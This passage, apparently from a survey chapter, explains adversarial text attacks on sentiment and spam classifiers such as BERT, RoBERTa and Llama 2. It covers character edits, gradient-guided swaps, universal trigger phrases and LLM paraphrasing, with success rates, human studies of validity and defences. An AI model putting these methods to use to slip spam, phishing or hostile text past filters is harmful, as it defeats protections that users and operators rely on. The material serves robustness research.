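Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, had searched less thoroughly with DeepWordBug. It first ranks the words by their effect on the classifier's score F. One version compares the end of the review with and without word i:

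F(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words at random, without checking whether each edit helped. With up to 30 character edits per review, it reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp Polarity from 95.9% to 34.5%. Misspelling randomly chosen words only reduced accuracy to 95.4%. But thirty edits are hard to overlook, since the average review had about 130 words.

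*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that tries five changes to each word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence the most. For "foolish", the options are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The attack can rank words by gradient if the attacker has the model's weights, and by confidence scores otherwise. On IMDB reviews, it flipped all the correct predictions of Amazon's sentiment service by changing 1.2% of the words, or two to three per review. It flipped 70.1% of the correct predictions of Google's service. These results are for the 2018 versions of the services, and the companies replied that they would fix the problem.

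TextBugger's changes aren't always so hard to notice. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that in a different set of tests, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, ran these attacks on one BERT model fine-tuned for SST-2 and added their own, Charmer. Charmer tries a space at every letter and every gap to find where a change matters most. At the 20 most promising places, it tries every character that appears in the dataset, keeps the most harmful edit and starts again, up to ten times. An SST-2 sentence has about 214 letters and gaps on average, so each round takes hundreds of queries.

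| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success rate | Average character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Confidence scores | 100% | 1.5 |
| TextFooler | Confidence scores | 95.2% | 17.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' typos | Confidence scores | 90.9% | 2.2 |
| GBDA (explained below) | Weights and gradients | 83.4% | 12.2 |
| DeepWordBug | Confidence scores | 81.4% | 3.7 |
| TextBugger | Confidence scores | 68.5% | 6.0 |

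Counting changed characters makes misspelling attacks seem less noticeable than they are. TextFooler's 17 character edits replace a few words with other correctly spelled words, whereas changing one or two letters leaves an obvious typo. Charmer can also alter short words and first letters, so a single edit can change a sentence's meaning by turning "not" into "now". Still, typos are common in genuine reviews, so a reader who notices one has little reason to suspect an attack.

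A faster version of Charmer also flipped 95.5% of Llama 2's SST-2 predictions, using 2.6 edits on average. Llama 2 is a generative model from 2023 with seven billion parameters and, like BERT, it splits words into subwords.

Attackers with few queries can rank the words without consulting the classifier at all. Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, did this by counting how often each word appears in positive and negative reviews:

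score(w) = log(P(w | positive) / P(w | negative))

Their program then misspells up to ten of the words that most strongly indicate the current label, making at most four attempts per word. With at most 40 queries, it reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 91.4% to 42.2%, or to 38.8% if it could also split and merge words. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 46.8% with all the edits allowed. Under the same limits, BERT's accuracy fell less on IMDB's longer reviews, from 88.0% to 58.6%, but it fell to 26.6% when the program could misspell 40 words.

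### Look-alike and invisible characters

Readers can't see some changes. The Cyrillic letter "о" looks like the Latin "o" but has a different code, so "good" spelled with Cyrillic "о"s won't match the vocabulary entry for "good". A zero-width space also has a code but takes up no room on the screen.

Whether these characters work depends on how the tokenizer cleans its input. The lower-case version of BERT strips accents and zero-width characters before looking up tokens in its vocabulary, so adding them has no effect. But it doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, and RoBERTa's tokenizer, which works on bytes, neither strips the added characters nor converts the Cyrillic letters. An attacker can make these changes without querying the classifier, although queries help to find the words where the changes affect its prediction.

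The strongest recent evidence comes from spam filtering, which is also a two-label task. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested spam-filtering apps, online services and downloadable models. To test the apps, they sent altered messages from a new SIM card to phones running them. They used only changes that survived delivery over a real phone network, and every system was vulnerable.

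### Following the gradient

An attacker with the model's weights can estimate the effect of a change without trying it. HotFlip, from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, does this for replacing one token with another. Let J be the loss for the correct label, eₐ the embedding of the present token, e_b that of its replacement, and g the gradient of J with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

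J(after the swap) − J(before) ≈ (e_b − eₐ) · g

The gradient gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and the difference between the embeddings gives the direction and length of the step. Suppose the embeddings have two entries, with eₐ = (1, 1), e_b = (0.2, −0.6) and g = (0.5, −1). The step is (−0.8, −1.6), and the estimated change in loss is −0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2. The swap is promising because it should raise the loss.

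One backward pass through the network gives the gradient g at every position. For a review of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this lets an attacker estimate the effect of about 600,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise take a query. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between two embeddings, so it can be inaccurate when they are far apart. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising sequences of changes and recomputes the gradient after each swap.

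Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested character swaps against a news classifier that processes text one character at a time. They also replaced whole words in SST reviews to fool a convolutional network, restricting the replacements with filters much like TextFooler's but with a stricter minimum word similarity of 0.8. With one or two replacements, the attack succeeded on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the network had classified correctly. One of these reviews complained that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, and replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the network's prediction to "positive".

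GBDA, a white-box attack from 2021, avoids choosing individual words until the end. At each position i it keeps an adjustable number θᵢⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

πᵢⱼ = exp((θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θᵢₖ + gᵢₖ)/T)

Here gᵢⱼ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a "temperature". The lower T is, the closer the probabilities come to selecting a single token. The classifier receives a blend of embeddings, Σⱼ πᵢⱼeⱼ, which might be 70% "good" and 30% "fine". The loss therefore changes smoothly with θ, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust all the positions at once. The optimiser pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, while two penalties keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original. At the end, GBDA draws actual tokens from the probabilities and tests the resulting texts.

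In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests, GBDA succeeded on 83.4% of SST-2 reviews, well below TextFooler's rate, even though TextFooler had no access to the weights. GBDA also took about nine seconds per review, while TextFooler took less than one. The two attacks work under different constraints, but having gradients doesn't guarantee a better attack.

### One phrase for many reviews

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used HotFlip's estimate to find universal triggers, fixed phrases that flip the predicted label of many reviews. The search starts by putting a dummy phrase such as "the the the" in front of each review in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch, replaces the trigger's tokens with those that should most increase the probability of the wrong label, and repeats.

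Finding the trigger phrase requires the model's weights, but using it takes no queries and no knowledge of the review. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) notes that some triggers also work on other models. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive SST reviews cut an LSTM's accuracy on them from about 86% to 29%. The search excluded openly emotional words, so the phrase doesn't work simply by contradicting the review. However, any reader would notice the nonsense, and a filter that blocks the phrase stops the attack on every review. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the phrase works without any tampering with the model's training.

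### Rewriting the whole sentence

SCPN, a paraphrase network that Iyyer and colleagues published in 2018, takes a sentence and a template (the top part of a parse tree) and paraphrases the sentence to fit that grammatical structure. For example, it might turn "The film is slow, but I enjoyed it" into "Although the film is slow, I enjoyed it". The attacker generates a paraphrase for each of several common templates, removes the poor ones and submits the rest. The attack needs only a few queries and no access to the model's weights. On SST, the paraphrases broke an LSTM's predictions on about 42% of sentences. The better paraphrases contain nothing suspicious, but when a template doesn't suit the sentence, the result is sometimes garbled or incomplete.

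In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan (2019) combined paraphrasing with character changes in a single network, arguing that too many misspellings can destroy a text's meaning.

T3, from 2020, needs white-box access. It encodes a sentence as vectors arranged along its grammatical tree, then uses gradients to find a small change to those vectors that produces the label the attacker wants. It decodes the changed vectors into a new sentence. The tree helps keep the output grammatical, but a small change in the vectors can still change the meaning a lot. T3's targets included a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews.

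A large language model can now write paraphrases without special training. The attacker asks it for paraphrases of a review, then submits them until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier returns confidence scores, the attacker can pass these back to the language model and ask for more paraphrases like the best one so far.

PromptAttack, from 2023, tells a language model to change a few letters, replace some words or restructure the sentence, and rejects results that stray too far from the original. It had GPT-3.5 alter SST-2 texts and then classify them, and its strongest version succeeded on about 75% of them. In some cases, adding ":)" was enough. Encoder classifiers might do better or worse, and newer models write much better paraphrases than GPT-3.5 did. Fluent rewriting is the hardest of these attacks to spot, because the text has no typos or odd synonyms. It can also most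 easily soften an opinion by accident, in which case the classifier may be right to change its label.

### Added text and hand-written tests

The simplest attacks add irrelevant text, such as a web address or a sentence that is trivially true. A reader can easily ignore the addition because the original words all remain. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, but has little control over the result.

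CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, includes a test that adds random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines and counts how often a model's prediction changes. The prediction changed on about 11% of the tweets for a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, and on about 7% for RoBERTa.

In other CheckList tests, people write sentence templates with known answers, and a program fills in the blanks to produce hundreds of cases. In a time-order test, for example, the writer might have hated an airline in the past but like it now, so the label should match the current opinion. BERT failed about 19% of these cases and RoBERTa 11%. Negation was harder when neutral words separated it from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given how busy it was, that the service was great". BERT failed about 74% of such cases and RoBERTa 30%.

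These percentages measure results on a fixed list of tests, not how often an attack succeeds. The tester writes the sentences before seeing how the model responds, so every model gets the same cases, and each failure points to a skill that the model lacks. A worst-case search adapts to the model, trying variations on one review until the model misclassifies one. A classifier can therefore pass the fixed tests and still fail under a search.

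Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tried a few preset changes on a spam filter built from DistilBERT. They replaced some letters with digits, added spaces and ended each message with a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time". The filter still caught all of the handful of spam messages they tested. Such a test may miss more damaging typos, since Pruthi and colleagues' program had to try every allowed typo in a sentence to find the single-letter change that halved BERT's accuracy.

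## Checking that the altered text still means the same

The similarity thresholds that the attacker chooses largely determine how many of an attack's flipped labels are real mistakes by the classifier. A lenient threshold raises the success rate partly by letting in texts whose sentiment has changed.

### Four ways to fail

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted the constraints on altered text into four groups and illustrated them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A constraint on meaning rules out "a winter's day", and one on grammar rules out "Shall I compares thee". A constraint on overlap limits how many characters or words may differ, which rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's". The last constraint, non-suspicion, requires the text to look as if nobody has tampered with it. "Am I gonna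 compare thee" keeps the meaning and is fairly grammatical, but anyone who knows the period would notice "gonna".

The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. A student disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, but people who download a pirated document don't care about alterations as long as they can read it.

TextFooler, attacking BERT on the MR dataset, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the new text negative. "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical, and "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is unidiomatic.

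To find out how common such failures are, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten paid workers judge each one. The workers saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). Individual ratings were noisy, with only about five of the ten workers, on average, choosing the most popular answer.

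For half of TextFooler's texts, the free grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Many were errors people seldom make. Across 3,115 texts from both attacks, "a" before a plural noun, as in "a grates", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. When workers were asked to pick out the altered sentences from a mixture, they flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the genuine ones.

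### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that people would accept. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, based on workers' ratings of word pairs. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, collected ratings for 100 texts at each, and chose 0.98. They also added LanguageTool as a filter. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method with these stricter rules.

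The table shows the attack success rate against BERT, with the average rating for preserved meaning in the last two rows. The middle rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
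| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

The word threshold lowers the attack's success rate much more than the sentence threshold does. Without the word threshold, the attack on IMDB succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98. This is probably because the reviews are long, and one bad replacement among 200 words barely changes the vector for the whole review.

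LanguageTool detects no new grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's texts because TFAdjusted uses LanguageTool to filter them. The checker also has trouble with MR, whose text is all in lower case. The suspicion test, in which workers tried to tell real MR sentences from altered ones, is better evidence. Their accuracy was 58.8% for TFAdjusted and 69.2% for TextFooler, compared with 50% for guessing.

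The same framework settles an argument about search methods. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack on IMDB by 99.7% to 97.0%, with an LSTM as the target. But the two attacks also had different constraints. Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints and ran them against BERT on 1,000 MR texts. Under TextFooler's rules, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% and the genetic search on 95.0%. Under TFAdjusted's rules, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search was therefore slightly better, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Changing the search method moved the success rate by four points at most, and changing the constraints moved it by about 80. (Their figures for TextFooler on MR don't quite agree, at 86.6% in one experiment and 91.1% in the other.)

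### Which threshold did the attack use?

Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler used a minimum word similarity of 0.5, not the 0.7 stated in Jin and colleagues' paper. The genetic attack's threshold was 0.75. Anyone comparing a new result with TextFooler's needs to know which value the experiment used.

Sentence thresholds are even easier to misread. TextFooler's official setting is 0.841, but this is an angular similarity, which relates to cosine similarity c as follows:

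angular similarity = 1 − arccos(c)/π

An angular similarity of 0.841 corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. TFAdjusted's 0.98 is also a cosine, but it is computed with a BERT model fine-tuned to compare sentences, so applying a 0.98 threshold to scores from TextFooler's Universal Sentence Encoder would not reproduce the same rule. Word-similarity thresholds are sometimes given as distances. For vectors of length one with cosine c, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, so a minimum similarity of 0.5 is equivalent to a maximum distance of 1, and 0.9 to about 0.45.

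Which versions of a text are compared can matter more than the similarity threshold. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured how much this helps the attack on short Yelp reviews. TextFooler flipped 91.4% of BERT's correct predictions with no sentence check and 90.5% with its own check, so the check did almost nothing. When they kept the threshold but compared every version with the original, success fell to 49.2%, which means nearly half of the attack's successes had depended on letting the text drift away in small steps.

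They then tightened both thresholds, always comparing the altered text with the original. A word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.90 gave an attack success rate of 25.2%, and raising the word threshold to 0.8 reduced it to 11.1%. The attack weakens gradually as the thresholds rise, so any single figure for BERT's robustness depends on which thresholds the tester chooses.

### The case that almost every attack is invalid

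Hauser and colleagues also made the strongest claim in this debate, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning. They examined the attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on Yelp reviews and on AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics.

For each attack, five workers rated each of 100 individual replacements from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning, seeing only a short stretch of the surrounding text. TextFooler averaged 3.47, PWWS 2.70, BERT-Attack 2.55 and BAE 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored at least 5, which means workers "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. Other workers rated pairs of words without any context. PWWS did much better in that test, averaging 3.83, because its dictionary synonyms often fit a different sense of the word from the one used in the text.

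To get from single replacements to whole attacks, Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If v is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

P(valid attack) ≈ p(1)v + p(2)v² + p(3)v³ + …

With v = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Suppose 10% of attacks change one word, 16% change two and 74% change three. The formula then gives 0.024 + 0.009 + 0.010, so about 4% of attacks would be valid. Using the real distribution of changes, Hauser and colleagues also estimated about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

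Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the replacements in a review are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is still generous. Readers probably object more to several changes together than to each alone, and most attacks choose their last replacement to stay close to the original, so it tends to be milder than the rest.

The estimate could also be too low. Some reviews contain many words with good synonyms and others contain few, so valid replacements may cluster in the same texts. In the extreme case where every attack changes three words and all the valid replacements fall in the same 24% of attacks, 24% of attacks are valid instead of 1.4%. Most attacks would still be invalid, but 24% is far from the estimate of 4%. Having people rate whole altered reviews would have avoided the problem.

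The choice of data is another weakness. Yelp is the only sentiment dataset in the study, and Hauser and colleagues used only reviews of at most 80 words, with an average of 46. They report the ratings for each attack but not for each dataset, so the news items may have raised or lowered the figures. Each percentage is based on only 100 replacements, so the true figure for TextFooler, reported as 24%, could be between about 16% and 32%.

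The larger issue is what should count as the same meaning, because a replacement can change what a sentence says without changing whether it is favourable. If "The pasta was superb" becomes "The noodles were superb", a strict judge may say the meaning has changed, but the review is still positive, and a classifier that now calls it negative has made a mistake.

### What readers make of the sentiment

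Jin and colleagues' own human study was far more favourable to TextFooler. Two native speakers with university-level education completed each task on 100 altered MR sentences. Their sentiment labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time. They rated grammar at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Similarity averaged 0.91, with "similar" scored as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0.

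On the same scale from 0 to 1, Morris and colleagues' MR rating of 3.37 would be about 0.59. Several differences could explain the gap. Jin and colleagues used sentences that had fooled an LSTM, which took slightly fewer changes than fooling BERT. They also asked whether the sentences were similar, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when one word reverses the meaning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge some failures. In a different task, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

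The wording of the similarity question can't explain the 92% agreement on sentiment, and a much larger study partly supports that figure. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, using IMDB, MR and Yelp texts of up to 50 words. Participants labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the 28% error rate.

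The next table compares these results with Hauser and colleagues' ratings. The two teams used different texts and scales, but they rank the four attacks in the same order.

| Attack | Replacements that preserve meaning (Hauser) | Texts given the correct sentiment (Dyrmishi) | Texts suspected of alteration (Dyrmishi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
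| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| None (original text) | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of its successes on short reviews are therefore valid if the test is whether people still see the original sentiment. They fail Jin and colleagues' stricter definition, which also requires the same meaning and natural language. BAE's texts fail both tests, since readers labelled 55.4% of them correctly, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

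Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but did not measurably affect whether people labeled it correctly. In Hauser and colleagues' formula, validity falls with every additional change, so the formula may describe meaning reasonably well but sentiment badly.

An earlier study, *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), found worse results for TextFooler. They attacked an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens, then asked people to judge the sentiment of the altered texts. For TextFooler, 69% of the answers matched the original label, compared with 86% for unaltered reviews. Another 21% gave the opposite label, and 10% were "cannot tell". Other attacks did worse, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the methods partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. They used only 50 altered texts per attack at this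 attack strength, so the 69% could be off by more than ten points.

### The attacks that survive

Despite these results, BERT is still vulnerable. TFAdjusted generated 825 adversarial examples from the 9,595 MR training texts. In one successful attack on MR, the reviewer had told people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's prediction, although the sentence is equally dismissive either way.

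Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts in full, which show what the stricter thresholds remove. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the lost successes should not have counted, because they changed the review's meaning. TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", for example, and a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. But it had also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which barely changes the lukewarm verdict, and TFAdjusted found no acceptable attack on that review. TFAdjusted's one success replaced "clever bits" with "clever traits" in a review that BERT had classified with only 60.8% confidence.

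TFAdjusted can miss valid adversarial examples because its strict thresholds reject some good replacements and its greedy search overlooks others, so its success rates don't measure how many reviews have a valid example. Hauser and colleagues' 96% to 99% has a related limitation. The attacks they studied stop at the first text that flips the label, so when that text is invalid, the review may still have a valid adversarial example.

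Attackers may also have no reason to be subtle. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want, and they propose a simple rule-based attack on that basis. Someone who wants a shop's software to label a hostile review positive still needs customers to understand the complaint, but odd wording or a few typos might not matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that fake news and phishing emails have to convince people as well as get past a filter, so clumsy text defeats the purpose. Under both arguments, the altered text must keep its meaning. They differ on whether it must also be grammatical and avoid suspicion, which depends on who will read it.

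### A defence built on the same criticism

Hauser and colleagues argue that many attacks work by giving BERT words that were rare in its training data. The words that TextFooler replaced had a median of 4,240 occurrences in the Yelp training data, while their replacements had a median of 19. If rare words are the problem, training on similar replacements should help, and it avoids the computation needed to run the attack.

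During training, their program uses gradients to find the 40% of words in each review that matter most, leaving out stop words. It replaces each with a random word whose similarity is above 0.5, and trains on both versions. A candidate v for the word w has this chance of being chosen:

p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σᵤ (1 − cos(w, u))

The sum runs over the candidates u. With two candidates at similarities of 0.6 and 0.9, the program picks the less similar one 80% of the time, which imitates the attacks' tendency to pick less similar words. On Yelp, this training cut TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%.

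A voting step follows when the classifier is in use. The program makes eight copies of the incoming review, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (again leaving stop words unchanged), and adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies. With both steps, TextFooler's success rate was 4.4% on Yelp and 3.9% on AG News. Clean accuracy was still 96.6% on Yelp and 93.8% on AG News.

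The voting results are weaker evidence than they look, because Hauser and colleagues attacked the classifier without voting and then checked how many of the finished texts the vote would correct. A real attacker would query the whole system, including the vote, and search for texts that still fool it. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be hard because the random copies make the scores a less reliable guide, but they did not test it. The 29.8% for training alone doesn't have this problem, because they ran TextFooler directly on the retrained model.

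The defence does not prove that the original attacks were invalid either, because training on random replacements would also teach a classifier to handle good synonyms it had rarely seen.

### Running a human check

The disagreements between these studies suggest that a better study would ask raters separately whether an altered text keeps its sentiment, whether it keeps its meaning, and whether it looks suspicious, because TextFooler's texts tend to keep the sentiment but change the meaning and look suspicious.

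When judging sentiment, people should see each altered text without its original, shuffled among unaltered texts, and should be able to answer "cannot tell". Dyrmishi and colleagues showed no participant both versions of a text in this part of their survey, since someone who remembers the original will tend to repeat its label. The unaltered texts are essential because people misread 11% of ordinary reviews, and without a baseline those errors would be attributed to the attack.

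Judges need to see the original and altered texts side by side, with the changes highlighted, and should decide whether the changes preserve the meaning. To test whether the alterations look suspicious, judges should read a mixture of original and altered texts and guess which ones were altered.

Paid workers' judgments also need checking. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers then added an explanation and test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch". Xu and colleagues accepted only workers who scored at least 80% on a ten-question quiz, and kept mixing in control questions afterwards.

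Small samples are a common weakness. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues' review of earlier work, the original study of BERT-Attack used three judges and that of PWWS used six. If 80% of 100 randomly chosen successful attacks are judged valid, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Judging each text several times reduces the noise from careless answers but not this margin. Tuning an attack beforehand can also improve the results of a human check. *PromptRobust* (2023) reports that five volunteers found at least 85% of altered texts acceptable, but these texts were instructions for language models, and the researchers had first adjusted each attack's settings to preserve the meaning.

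### Can a language model do the judging?

Older automatic checks have performed poorly. Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise acceptable sentences, and it rated strings of jumbled words as very acceptable. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people said that 40.6% of altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. High sentence similarity doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved either. BAE requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.936, stricter than TextFooler's 0.878, yet its texts got the worst ratings for meaning.

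A large language model can read the original and altered reviews and answer the same questions as human judges, which is a much better test than comparing vectors. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) evaluated an attack in which a language model helps to choose the replacements. Human judges and GPT-4 both preferred its texts to those of earlier attacks. That is encouraging, but people and GPT-4 can agree on which attack is better and still disagree about many individual reviews.

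Judging is harder inside the attack's search loop, because the program tries candidates until one passes and so tends to find the judge's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing constraints by attacking them directly, the way others attack classifiers. A language-model judge should be tested the same way, especially if the same model wrote the altered texts.

The practical solution is to let a language model judge every text and have people check a random sample of its decisions, including its rejections. Suppose an attack flips 720 of 900 correct predictions, and the model accepts 300 of the altered texts and rejects 420. People check 100 from each group and find that 90 of the accepted texts and 20 of the rejected ones are valid. The estimated number of valid adversarial examples is then

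300 × 0.90 + 420 × 0.20 = 354

The attack's success rate is 354/900, or 39%, when only valid examples count as successes, compared with the 80% reported by the attack program. Counting only the texts the model accepted gives 33%. Two hundred human judgements are enough to correct the model's errors here, but human judgement is still needed because validity depends on how people read the text.

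## Why small changes flip the prediction

Some altered reviews fool BERT even though their sentiment hasn't changed, so replacements that change the sentiment can't explain every successful attack. Researchers have proposed that BERT relies on a few cue words, that it has rarely seen the replacement words, that fine-tuning erases useful knowledge from pretraining, and that small changes add up across tokens. These explanations are compatible, and many experimental results fit more than one.

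### Reliance on a few cue words

Fine-tuning rewards a classifier for using any word that helps predict the label, even if it expresses no opinion. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, "horror" becomes evidence of a negative review. If a classifier depends on a handful of such words, an attacker can remove most of its evidence by replacing them, while a human reader can still judge the sentiment from the rest of the review.

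Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one editor changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The edits produced 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Words like "horror" usually stay in both versions, so a classifier that relies on them will tend to give both the same label and get one wrong.

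The table shows accuracy on the original and revised test reviews. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple model that adds up a learned weight for each word.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both of these sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
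| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. It had given large positive weights to "romantic" and "my", and large negative ones to "horror" and "script". BERT lost only about five points, so it seems to rely much less on irrelevant cue words.

Adding the revised reviews to the 19,000 originals improved BERT's accuracy on revised reviews by 5.6 points without lowering its accuracy on the originals. BERT also did better on text from other websites when half of its 3,400 training reviews were revised. On Yelp, its accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 85.3% after training on 3,400 originals. But a BERT model could distinguish revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so some of the improvement on revised reviews may come from learning how the editors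 write.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on reviews with the passages that editors had changed deleted. The SVM still reached 57.8% on intact reviews, but BERT got 49.2%, which is no better than chance. With this little data, BERT learned nothing useful from the leftover words.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used edits made by researchers instead of paid workers. A contrast set consists of slightly edited versions of a test example, usually with a different correct label. The editors don't check how a model responds while they work, so that the set doesn't just reflect one model's weaknesses. On 488 IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder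 to read.

BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the remaining 22.2%, so in nearly every failed pair it got only one version wrong, giving the same label to two reviews with opposite sentiments. Adversarial examples expose the opposite mistake, where the label changes but the sentiment doesn't, so a classifier could do well on one test and badly on the other. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal errors but can't show that a classifier is right about all the other possible edits.

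Most of the words that attackers replace are not opinion words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 attacks that 43 paid workers wrote by hand against a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews. Only 23% of the words the workers replaced appeared in a sentiment dictionary, compared with 20% for the automated attack TextFooler. The attacks were somewhat more likely to succeed when the replaced words had a larger effect on the classifier's confidence (a correlation of 0.26).

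One could test the cue-word explanation directly by running TextFooler on two BERT classifiers, one trained only on original reviews and the other on an equal number of original and revised ones. If both were equally easy to fool, cue words could not be the main reason the attack works. Kaushik and colleagues showed that BERT uses some misleading cues, but they didn't attack their classifiers, so their results don't show how much these cues help an attacker.

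### Rare and unfamiliar words

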